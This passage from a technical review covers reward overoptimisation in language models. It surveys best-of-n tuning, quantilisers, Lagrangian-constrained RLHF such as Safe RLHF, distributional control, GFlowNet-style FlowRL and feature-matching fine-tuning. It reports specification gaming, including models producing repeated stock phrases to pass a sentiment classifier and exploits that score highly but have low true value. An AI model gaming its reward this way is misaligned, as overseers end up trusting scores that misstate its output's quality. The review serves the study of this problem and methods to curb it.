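where v′ is the slope of v. Raising n shifts the weight towards high percentiles. If v rises and then falls, the high percentiles contribute the negative part of the integral, so once the slope is negative it stays negative. An evaluator with separate flaws at different score levels offers no such assurance. A developer who sees the true reward improving at n = 1,000 can't conclude that it improved all the way there, or that it will go on improving.

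### Finding the threshold

Khalaf and colleagues' procedure for finding the best setting, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. The true scores might come from a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every answer. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles and then searches numerically for the setting at which the average true reward stops changing. For best-of-n it solves

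∫₀¹ v(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

and rounds n to a whole number. For soft best-of-n it keeps n fixed and looks for the temperature at which the true reward of the chosen answer no longer correlates with its proxy percentile.

The slope is also zero at the bottom of a dip, so a user should check that the solution is a peak. Anyone with true scores can simply try several values of n and keep the best. Khalaf and colleagues suggest doing this when only preference data is available.

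In their first experiment, they generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post with Pythia, a small open language model, and treated a reward model's scores as the true reward. They made a deliberately flawed proxy by reversing the order of the top 5% to 20% of summaries and leaving the other scores unchanged. They then measured how often the selected summary beat a random one by at least 10% in true reward. This rate rose and then fell as n increased. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature did about 10% better on this measure than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples onwards.

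The second experiment used proxies whose flaws arose in training instead of being designed. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters had written 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the true scores. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 preference labels from AlpacaRM, either clean or with 25% noise. They repeated each combination with four random seeds and tested the proxies on 800 prompts.

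Gaming was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data. With some proxies, though, the true reward fell as soon as a second sample was added, so n = 1 was best. In some runs with noisy labels, the true reward stayed flat or fell at first and improved only at large n. Where gaming occurred, soft best-of-n with a suitable temperature reached the same peak as best-of-n and then stayed almost level as n grew. The proxies were tiny by current standards, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often today's evaluators would produce each pattern.

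### Quantilisers

Best-of-n always takes the top-scoring answer, so every extra sample optimises the proxy harder. Jessica Taylor's quantiliser, published in 2016, instead ranks actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The actions come from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely they are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes the rule in its 2015 announcement *New paper*.

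The safety guarantee has a short proof. Within the top fraction, restricting the draw divides each action's base probability p₀(a) by q. Outside it, the new probability is zero. So the new probability p(a) is never more than p₀(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any harm that the proxy overlooks, with c(a) never negative. Then

Σ p(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p₀(a) c(a).

A quantiliser causes at most 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution, which is ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better on the proxy. The same limit holds for best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q.

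In the three-answer example, the top tenth consists of the second answer and the exploit. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks the second answer 99% of the time, giving a mean true value of 1.98, which is higher than best-of-n achieves at any n. At q = 0.01 the mean true value drops to 1.80, and at q = 0.001 the quantiliser always picks the exploit. As q falls, the mean proxy reward rises from 2.06 to 2.60 and then to 8. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that the acceptable level of risk is a setting that seems to improve performance as the designer adjusts it, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

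The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If the base distribution includes a disastrous action one time in a hundred, and the proxy rates that action highest, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 takes it every time. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect better when a human teacher supplies the base distribution. A teacher may forget to penalise some failures, but is unlikely to overlook mistakes they often make themselves. This reasoning is weaker when a language model supplies the base distribution, because the model may cheat in ways its designers never would.

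Repeated use weakens the guarantee too. Ten separate choices at q = 0.1 can make a particular harmful sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but assumes that costs are independent.

Sriraman and Block derive the same rule for language models in a different way. Their program draws N answers, keeps the best N/M and returns one at random, which makes it a quantiliser with q = 1/M. They prove that the harm from proxy errors depends on M, not N. Extra samples only locate the top fraction more precisely, so a developer can use more computation without optimising the proxy more strongly. The developer still has to choose M, and the paper has no experiments showing how hard that is.

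### Distrusting unusual answers

Other recent methods try to be more selective about which high scores to believe. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can get worse without any change in the evaluator, simply because n is too large. Their alternative replaces the exponential in the tilted distribution with a straight line:

p(y) = p₀(y) · max{0, (r(y) − c) / β}.

The constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. A larger β keeps the result closer to the base model. For a fixed β, the paper proves a minimum level of performance that holds no matter how many samples the program draws.

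Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n and the new method on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini as the base model and up to 8,192 samples per question. With the weakest of four evaluators, best-of-n was 5.6% less accurate than the base model alone, while the new method was 0.9% more accurate. With the largest evaluator, best-of-n gained 13.1% and the new method 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The comparison favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for it but left n at 8,192 for best-of-n. Sriraman and Block say that if the goal is to win comparisons, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal, and the straight-line method can do far worse than their own method.

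Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, adjust the score of each answer instead. They train a small network to predict the evaluator's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. This amounts to adding a second energy term that is low for familiar answers. They first put both terms on a common scale, which deals with the problem of units.

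The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B as the base model and measured accuracy at the best n and at n = 512. The prediction network was trained only on GSM8K but was also tested on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Hard).

| Test | Evaluator alone | Evaluator with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
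| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three tests. But on the two unfamiliar ones, Yu and colleagues got their best results by ignoring the evaluator's score and choosing the most typical answer. Using the score made results worse on those tests, and a better evaluator might have helped more than using this one cautiously. The penalty also depends on exploits looking unusual, so a wrong answer that closely resembles the base model's ordinary work would keep nearly all of its inflated score.

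## Adding constraints to text generation and fine-tuning

A designer who distrusts an evaluator's highest scores can have a system satisfy a constraint instead of maximizing its score. The designer can apply the constraint while a trained model generates text, or during fine-tuning as a limit on the model's average output. In practice, most methods turn the constraint back into a weighted term in a sum, and the weight determines how much the output can violate it.

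### Searching for text with low energy

Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, steer an unmodified language model, GPT2-XL, by adding up one energy term for each requirement:

E(y) = −Σᵢ λᵢ fᵢ(y).

Each fᵢ is higher when the text y better meets requirement i, and the designer sets its weight λᵢ. For a sentence that has to contain certain keywords, the fᵢ measure how probable the sentence is under a language model when read both forwards and backwards, how well it covers the keywords, and how naturally the keywords would follow it.

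The program looks for low energy by following the slope of the landscape, which is awkward for text because there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". So Qin and colleagues represent each position in the sentence as a list of scores, one for every word in the vocabulary, which amounts to a blend of words. The program starts from the base model's ordinary output and repeats

y ← y − η · (slope of E at y) + random noise

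The program repeats the update 2,000 times, with a step size η of 0.1. To turn the blend back into words, it takes the base model's most likely candidates for each position and picks the one with the highest score in the blend. For the keyword task, it also adds the keywords to the candidates.

With the right amount of noise, this procedure (called Langevin dynamics) samples from the Gibbs distribution. Qin and colleagues reduce the noise during the run to a hundredth of its initial level, so the last steps are close to plain minimisation. They then draw several texts and keep the best. The base model constrains the search both as an energy term and as a filter on the final words. Calling −E a reward would not change the method.

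COLD included 94.5% of the required keywords, compared with 91.0% for NeuroLogic, a search method designed for keyword tasks. But readers rated its fluency lower, at 2.07 on a three-point scale against 2.53. The same trade-off appeared when COLD wrote the missing middle sentence of a story. Removing any one of three constraints raised the grammar rating from 4.17 out of 5 to between 4.35 and 4.61, but slightly lowered the story's overall coherence. Because these constraints are soft, a clumsy sentence with every keyword can have a lower energy than a good sentence that leaves one out.

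### Requiring that half of the biographies be of women

Some requirements apply to a model's outputs collectively, such as a requirement that half of the biographies it generates be about women. A reward that scores each text separately can't express this directly. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) specify the required average and look for the distribution that achieves it with the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

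Let φ(y) be 1 if a biography is of a woman and 0 otherwise. The solution is a tilted distribution,

p(y) = p₀(y) exp(λ φ(y)) / Z,

with λ chosen so that the average of φ comes out right. Since a tilted distribution gives the best trade-off between average reward and KL divergence, no other distribution with the same average can be closer to the base model.

Khalifa and colleagues started with a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies. It wrote about women 7.4% of the time, so the odds were about 1 to 12.5. Even odds require exp(λ) = 12.5, or λ ≈ 2.53. After rescaling, each biography of a woman becomes 6.8 times as likely and each remaining biography 0.54 times as likely. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.65 nats.

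A reward of 1 for every biography of a woman, with a KL penalty at a temperature of 1/2.53 ≈ 0.40, has exactly the same target as the constraint. Maximising that reward without the penalty would produce only biographies of women. The constraint's advantage is that a program can calculate the strength of the reward from the required average. The program draws texts from the base model, weights them by exp(λφ), and adjusts λ until the weighted average of φ is close to 50%.

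The formula can score a biography but can't generate one, so Khalifa and colleagues trained another model to imitate the target distribution. About 36% of that model's biographies were about women, short of the 50% they wanted. The target distribution itself may explain part of the gap, because they stopped adjusting λ once the squared error was below 0.01, which allows an average as low as 40%. When they asked for 40% scientists, the share rose from 1.5% to about 20%. When they asked for only scientists, half of them women, 74.7% of the biographies were about scientists and 28.8% were about women.

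Even if exactly 50% of the biographies were about women, any stereotypes in how the base model writes about women would remain, because the tilt multiplies the probability of every biography of a woman by the same factor. A designer who wants to reduce those stereotypes has to add further constraints.

### Text that satisfied the classifier

Khalifa and colleagues also ran 17 experiments in which each text had to meet a requirement, such as containing the word "Paris" or being classified as "very positive". The target is the base model restricted to texts that meet the requirement, which is the same as conditioning on a high proxy score. They compared their method with three kinds of reinforcement learning. The clearest case of specification gaming occurred with the "very positive" classifier.

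A model trained only to pass the classifier wrote "This beautiful beautiful quality production quality high quality". Another model was also trained with a KL penalty, and 4,418 of its 10,000 samples were the sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" A second stock phrase from news websites accounted for 3,560 more. These sentences are fluent and the classifier accepted them, but someone who asks for very positive writing would not want the same appeal to readers thousands of times.

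In theory, the KL penalty should have prevented this. A pass-or-fail reward leaves the proportions among passing texts unchanged, so the appeal could make up 44% of the samples only if it was already about that common among the base model's positive texts. The distributional method, which targets those same texts, produced varied sentences such as "This book is incredibly rich, entertaining, and extremely enjoyable", so the penalised model had probably failed to reach its target.

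The remaining comparison isolates the difference between sampling from an energy function and minimising it. Khalifa and colleagues trained a model to maximise the average value of their own energy-based target, which favours the single text with the lowest energy. All 10,000 samples were the appeal for journalism, although the same energy function gave varied text when the model learned to sample from it.

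Across the 17 experiments, the distributional method gave the most diverse text and stayed closest to GPT-2, but the model with the KL penalty met the requirements slightly more often. The distributional method was still meeting them less than 100% of the time when training stopped.

### Letting the penalty adjust itself

In fine-tuning, a constraint usually limits an average. Suppose R(y) is a reward for helpfulness and C(y) is a cost for harm, and write J_R and J_C for their averages over the model's responses. The constrained problem is to

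maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ 0.

The standard method introduces a multiplier λ, which is never negative, and forms the Lagrangian

L = J_R − λ J_C.

Training alternates between updating the model to raise L and updating λ, which rises if the average cost is above the limit and falls if it is below. The penalty therefore grows while the model keeps breaking the constraint, and helpfulness can get more weight when the cost is well below the limit.

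λ is constant between updates, so each training step uses an ordinary reward, R − λC, or the energy −R + λC. With a KL penalty, the ideal result for a given λ is the tilted distribution for this combined reward. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives the general form, with several multipliers weighting several constraints.

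In the three-answer example at temperature 1, suppose the exploit has a cost of 1, the other answers have a cost of 0, and the average cost may be at most 0.01. With λ at zero, the exploit has a probability of 48.4%, so λ rises. The exploit's probability falls to 11.3% at λ = 2 and 1.7% at λ = 4, then reaches 1% at about λ = 4.53, where λ settles. The mean true value is then 1.22. The designer doesn't have to guess the size of the penalty, but does have to supply a cost function that detects the exploit.

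The method also partly solves the problem that learned energies have no fixed units. When the limit is zero, doubling every energy halves the multiplier and leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Any other limit is in the evaluator's own units, so somebody has to decide what it means.

### Separate models for help and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to a chatbot. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Their agreement was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the safety data. The cost model learned to give harmful responses positive costs and safe ones negative costs.

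They updated the multiplier with the rule

ln λ_new = ln λ + α λ J_C.

With α = 0.04 and λ = 1, a cost of 2 above the limit raises λ by about 8% at each update.

Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B in three rounds, collecting new comparisons and retraining both evaluators each time. From the second round on, they also tried to provoke harmful responses and added the successful prompts to the training data. On a separate set of prompts, crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca's responses as harmful but only 2.45% of the final model's. They also rated the final model as more helpful, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse.

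These human labels are good evidence that, at least on those prompts, the model did not satisfy the cost model without actually being safe, even though the cost model misclassified about one in seven test responses in the third round. The constraint may not account for all of the improvement, because two rounds of new attacks and retrained evaluators would probably have helped training with an ordinary reward as well.

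Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high or low weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 improved the model less than Safe RLHF did, according to GPT-4. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier has the same ideal result, because with the KL penalty each weighted sum has only one best distribution. Safe RLHF's advantage must therefore come either from the course of training or from the lack of a good weight among the seven.

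### What an average can hide

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average cost instead. The low costs of very safe responses can then offset the high costs of harmful ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +40 have an average cost of −0.5, which meets a limit of zero even though one response in ten is seriously harmful.

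Several later papers try to tighten the constraint. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines safety for each prompt and response, so a safe answer can't compensate for a dangerous one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, and proposes limits that hold with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that switches on when the average cost exceeds the limit. This removes one source of instability, but safe responses can still offset a harmful one in the average.

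The instability arises because the usual guarantees for the Lagrangian method apply to the average of the model's versions during training. The final version may be above or below the limit, and nobody can usefully average the weights of large language models. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* presents a training algorithm for which the final version of the model provably converges.

All these guarantees concern the evaluator's scores. A small experiment in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) used data from the Safe RLHF project to maximise safety while requiring a minimum average helpfulness. The system chose between two candidate responses to each prompt. Its shortfall in helpfulness fell from 0.2394 to 0.0006 in training and to zero on test data. This shows that the optimiser works, but learned models supplied both scores, so the experiment doesn't show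 that readers would find the chosen responses helpful or safe.

### Stopping where a reward stops being useful

If the true objective rises and then falls as the proxy increases, a designer could find the peak and tell the system to stop there. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, using GPT-2 models that wrote the next line of an everyday conversation. Of the two rewards, one measured word overlap with the real reply, and the other checked whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question. The stand-in for the true objective was the average of six automatic measures of text quality and diversity. Moskovitz and colleagues chose it so that overoptimisation would occur and didn't intend it as a model of human preferences.

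They first trained models on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, and watched the quality score rise and fall. Because the rewards are correlated, the best combination differs from the two separate peaks. They therefore fitted a surface to the results and took its highest point, an overlap of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48, as the thresholds. They then compared ordinary RLHF with three ways of using those thresholds:

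| Goal | Condition on each average reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the weighted rewards | At most the threshold | Unstable, and worse than the other two constrained methods |
| Stay close to the base model | At least the threshold | Better than ordinary RLHF, but intent overshot |
| Stay close to the base model | Equal to the threshold | Best at the end of training |

The literal cap did worst of the three because its multipliers oscillated. The equality constraint worked better partly because its multiplier can become negative. Once the average reward overshoots the target, energy rises with reward instead of falling, so further reward is penalised. The method also stayed more stable than ordinary RLHF when training ran three times as long.

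But the thresholds have to be accurate. Raising them by 10% pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful, and lowering them by 10% made quality level off lower. Finding the right thresholds requires access to the true objective. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a version that searches for them within one longer run, but it still has to check the true objective from time to time.

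Even a well-chosen threshold can fail if it applies to the average proxy score. In the three-answer example, 2 looks like an ideal target because it is the best answer's score. The table shows the distribution closest to the base model under three versions of that requirement.

| Requirement | First answer | Second answer | Third answer (the exploit) | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average score is 2 | 71.9% | 16.2% | 12.0% | 1.04 |
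| Every answer scores at least 2 | 0% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 1.98 |
| Every answer scores exactly 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.00 |

The system meets the required average by mixing mediocre answers with occasional exploits, because an exploit that scores 8 easily raises the average. The result is worse than the base model's 1.10. When each answer only needs to score at least 2, there is no incentive to score higher, so the exploit appears only as often as it does among the base model's qualifying answers. But an exploit that scored exactly 2 would have met all three requirements.

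### Good enough while writing

Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people often satisfice, meaning they look for a good enough option instead of the best one. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies this idea to a language model in use. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. For each new token (a word or part of a word), SITAlign takes ten candidates from a base model and estimates how a response continuing from each would score. It then calculates the multipliers with a quick approximation and samples from the resulting tilted distribution. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a newer method that also balances reward and cost during use, without changing the model's weights.

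*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* justified a threshold by scoring ordinary responses from the chatbot Zephyr-7B with a harmlessness evaluator, on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 classified more than 90% of the responses that scored above −12 as harmless, so raising the score further seemed to bring little benefit. With the threshold in place, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties on helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of a method that maximises a weighted sum. But the weighted-sum method did better on harmlessness, so a different choice of weights might have closed much of the gap in helpfulness.

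The 90% figure also comes from responses that nobody had selected for their scores. A search that maximises helpfulness while keeping the score above −12 may favour the harmful responses that the evaluator misses, because some of them will be the most helpful answers to a dangerous request. The paper does not settle whether satisficing reduces overoptimisation. Its thresholds apply only to the secondary rewards, so the search still favours responses that the helpfulness evaluator overrates.

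## Training a model to match a distribution

Training a model to match a target distribution also removes the incentive for ever-higher scores. A model that produces an answer more often than the target distribution does fails to match it, however well that answer scores. The target can come from a reward converted into probabilities or from a collection of reference answers.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

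Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, build objects step by step, for example by assembling a molecule from fragments. They are trained to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its reward, so an object with twice the reward should appear twice as often. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced them in 2021, and researchers have applied them to drug discovery, where chemists want several different candidates to test because a molecule's computed score is only a proxy for how it will behave in the laboratory.

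In the three-answer example, sampling in proportion to the scores of 1, 2 and 8 produces the exploit 73% of the time (8/11). That is poor if the system gives a single answer. But ten samples have an 87% chance of including the best answer, the second, so someone able to test all ten would probably find it. The variety helps only if the final choice is made by an evaluator more accurate than the scores.

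The name comes from picturing probability as water in a network of pipes. A total flow Z enters at the start, divides wherever there is a choice of next step, and leaves through the finished objects. Training adjusts the splits until the flow out of each object equals its reward. The probability of building an object is then its reward divided by Z.

Several orders of assembly can lead to the same molecule, which complicates the accounting. A text written from left to right has only one route, so the condition for a balanced flow is simply

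Z · p(y) = R(y),

where p(y) is the model's probability of writing the text y, and R(y) is its reward, which can't be negative. Taking logarithms of both sides and squaring the difference gives the trajectory-balance loss:

( log Z + log p(y) − log R(y) )².

### FlowRL

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, adapted this loss to language models that solve mathematics and programming problems. They set R(y) to p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/T), where r(y) is the usual reward, so the loss becomes

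( log Z + log p(y) − log p₀(y) − r(y)/T )².

This is zero for every text only when p is the tilted distribution, which is also the optimum of KL-penalised training. A small network, trained together with the language model, estimates log Z from the question.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, with fresh samples from the model, the average slope of the trajectory-balance loss is proportional to the slope of the KL divergence from the target. Reward maximisation with a KL penalty minimises the same divergence, so each step of the basic method moves the model, on average, in the same direction. They nevertheless present FlowRL as a shift from maximising reward to matching a distribution.

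The temperature is also very low. Zhu and colleagues set 1/T to 15 and rescale the rewards in each group of sampled answers to have mean zero and standard deviation one. If the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, the rescaled rewards for right and wrong answers differ by about 2 or more, which multiplies the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by at least exp(30), or about ten trillion.

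FlowRL also divides log-probabilities by the length of the answer, because long answers otherwise make training unstable. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if all answers have the same length L, this divides the temperature by L again. The target is then almost exactly the base model restricted to correct answers, with their relative frequencies unchanged, so it preserves variety among them but barely restrains the pursuit of reward.

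### Replacing the learned constant

Liu and colleagues found that the network for log Z made training unstable. The size of FlowRL's gradient, which determines how the weights change, exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps, while in their own method, GFlowRL, it never exceeded 6.2. Replacing the network's output with random numbers didn't reduce the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model (36.2%, against 35.6% with the network), but it reduced that of a 32-billion-parameter model by 3.7 points.

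Log Z is the same for every answer to a question, so in the basic method an error in it cancels out on average and only adds noise to the updates. This may explain why random numbers did so little harm to the smaller model.

GFlowRL estimates log Z from the group of answers that training has already sampled:

log Z ≈ average of [ r(y)/T + log p₀(y) − log p(y) ].

Once the model matches the target, the expression in brackets equals log Z for every answer. Until then, the average plays much the same role as the group mean in GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with that mean. GFlowRL also limits the influence of answers that are far out of balance. Removing that limit lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 40.9% to 37.0%.

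### Accuracy and diversity

Both papers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models for mathematics and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for programming. They compared the results with those of three algorithms that maximise reward: REINFORCE++, PPO and GRPO. The mathematics scores in the table are averages over six benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem. A language model graded the variety of solutions to competition problems on a scale from 1 to 5.

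| Method | Mathematics, 7B model | Mathematics, 32B model | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.0% | 22.7% | 30.7% | – |
| REINFORCE++ | 31.5% | 27.1% | 30.5% | – |
| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% | 35.1% | 1.15 |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% | 32.8% | 1.21 |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% | 37.4% | 2.64 |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% | 50.4% | 38.6% | 3.93 |

FlowRL didn't win everywhere. On one mathematics benchmark, AMC 2023, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.5% with FlowRL and 64.5% with GRPO.

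The difference in diversity is large. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a problem about boxes with a fixed surface area and volume, the model trained with GRPO applied the same inequality three times and got stuck. The model trained with FlowRL tried making two sides equal, which led to a cubic equation and the correct answer.

Yet the extra variety had little visible effect on programming results. FlowRL led PPO by 2.3 points in average accuracy on LiveCodeBench, but by 1.8 points when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. If the more varied answers had included many solutions that PPO's model couldn't find, the second lead should have been larger.

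GFlowRL's advantage over GRPO was smaller on newer and stronger models. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, and FlowRL failed to converge on either. GFlowRL beat GRPO by 2.5 points on the smaller model and just under 1 point on the larger, though on the larger model it trained for only 30 steps and GRPO trained for 100.

These comparisons don't establish that matching a distribution caused the gains. In Liu and colleagues' listed settings, GRPO has no KL penalty, whereas GFlowRL's loss always includes the base model. A fairer test would give GRPO a penalty with the same target. GFlowRL's lead over FlowRL is also uncertain. Both papers report identical FlowRL scores, so the scores probably come from the earlier experiments, which sampled 8 answers per question during training, while GFlowRL's settings specify 16.

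### Matching the features of reference answers

Energy-Based Fine-Tuning (EBFT) takes its target from reference answers. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues designed it in *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) to correct a weakness of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the next token of a reference answer. The model continues only correct text during that training, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes, so one error can lead to others.

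EBFT therefore trains on continuations that the model writes itself. A frozen copy of the original model reads each continuation together with its prompt. Activations from three depths of this copy form a long list of numbers, φ, which describes the features of the text. For each prompt, the feature-matching loss is

‖ average φ of the model's continuations − average φ of the reference continuations ‖²,

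and training tries to lower its average over all prompts. Usually there is only one reference answer per prompt. Using that answer in place of the reference average adds a constant to the expected loss, which doesn't affect training.

From this loss, Jelassi and colleagues derive a reward for each sampled continuation ŷ, given a reference y:

r(ŷ) = 2 φ(ŷ) · φ(y) − 2 φ(ŷ) · (average φ of the other samples).

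The dot product of two feature lists is large when the texts are similar, so the first term rewards resemblance to the reference and the second penalises resemblance to the model's other samples. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account by the same team, explains that the second term keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output.

### Why the second term prevents collapse

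Suppose a question has two good answers, A and B, with completely different features: φ(A) = (1, 0) and φ(B) = (0, 1). People give A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. If the model gives A with probability p, the average rewards are

A: 1.2 − 2p

B: 0.8 − 2(1 − p).

With only the first term, the reward would always be 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so training would push p to 1. With both terms, the reward for A falls as the model gives A more often. At p = 1, the reward is −0.8 for A and 0.8 for B. The two rewards are equal only at p = 0.6, where the model gives each answer as often as people do.

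A fixed reward leads to collapse because its average is a straight-line function of the probabilities. The feature-matching loss in this example is 2(p − 0.6)², a curve with its minimum at p = 0.6. A KL penalty also adds a curved term to the objective.

A designer can weaken the second term to get answers closer to the reference. In the example, halving it moves the balance to p = 0.7, and cutting it to a fifth or less restores the full collapse. When Jelassi and colleagues halved or removed the term, the model became worse at predicting held-out reference text unless they also trained it on next-token prediction. With the full term, prediction improved.

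Their main experiments used a modified reward, which makes the second term much cruder. They took four samples per prompt and rescaled the features so that no direction would dominate. They show that with thousands of features and so few samples, this rescaling makes any two different continuations count as completely unlike each other. In practice, the second term then penalises a continuation only if it exactly duplicates another in the group. A model could avoid this penalty by changing a few words.

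### Where the energy comes in

EBFT updates the model by policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes continuations with above-average rewards more likely. EBFT therefore still trains on a reward, but the reward changes as the model's outputs change.

The energy appears only in a theoretical version. If the feature-matching loss includes a KL penalty, the best distribution is

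p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(−χ · φ(y)),

where the energy χ · φ(y) is a weighted sum of the text's features. This has the same form as Khalifa and colleagues' solution for making half of all biographies about women, but with thousands of features instead of one. Jelassi and colleagues left the KL term out of their experiments. Their program never calculates χ or the energy either, unlike methods that train a reward model as an energy function.

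### Coding and translation

Jelassi and colleagues compared EBFT with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check supplies the reward. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B for coding and Llama-3.2-1B for translation. RLVR's reward was based on whether a program passed all its unit tests for coding, and on BLEU for translation, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

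The table gives each method's best results when training started from the base model. Cross-entropy measures how poorly a model predicts held-out reference text. COMET is a learned evaluator of translation quality. The reported feature-matching loss includes the natural variation among reference answers, so even a perfect model would score above zero.

| Measure | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | RLVR | EBFT |
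|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: accuracy | 48.4% | 48.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| Coding: at least one success in 16 | 71.5% | 72.8% | 75.2% | 77.1% |
| Coding: cross-entropy (lower is better) | 0.338 | 0.289 | 0.774 | 0.207 |
| Coding: feature-matching loss (lower is better) | 0.361 | 0.315 | 0.442 | 0.258 |
| Translation: COMET | 0.644 | 0.717 | 0.697 | 0.725 |
| Translation: BLEU | 0.074 | 0.160 | 0.176 | 0.182 |
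| Translation: cross-entropy (lower is better) | 1.870 | 1.782 | 2.454 | 1.670 |
| Translation: feature-matching loss (lower is better) | 0.637 | 0.690 | 0.641 | 0.578 |

EBFT roughly matched RLVR's coding accuracy without running any tests during training. It also predicted reference text better than supervised fine-tuning did, even though supervised fine-tuning optimises for that directly. Jelassi and colleagues attribute this to the rescaled features, which make the loss approximate cross-entropy when the model is already close to the data. EBFT also works where no automatic check exists. On raw Python code without tests, it reached 54.8% accuracy, compared with 50.4% for supervised fine-tuning.

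RLVR's poor cross-entropy is less surprising, because its reward didn't encourage imitating reference texts and the runs had no KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning before RLVR halved its cross-entropy on coding to 0.389. After this fine-tuning, RLVR also slightly outperformed EBFT on coding problems when each model had one randomly sampled attempt, by 52.9% to 51.0%.

One pass through the coding data took about 36 hours with EBFT, compared with half an hour with supervised fine-tuning, though Jelassi and colleagues hadn't fully optimised their program.

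The translation results contain weak evidence of specification gaming, though Jelassi and colleagues don't describe it that way. RLVR beat supervised fine-tuning on BLEU, the proxy it was maximising, but did worse on COMET. Some of its translations continued into lists of other languages, and one turned "no more available rooms" into "more rooms". The evidence is weak because the base model also produced such lists, and RLVR improved on the base model by both measures. After a round of supervised fine-tuning, RLVR's COMET score also rose to 0.724, higher than supervised fine-tuning alone.

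### Flawed rewards and references

None of these three studies deliberately gave a model a flawed reward. The FlowRL and GFlowRL experiments measured accuracy and diversity. Jelassi and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration, which in their work means how closely the model's outputs follow the statistics of reference texts. A model could score well on all of these measures and still exploit a flaw in its reward.

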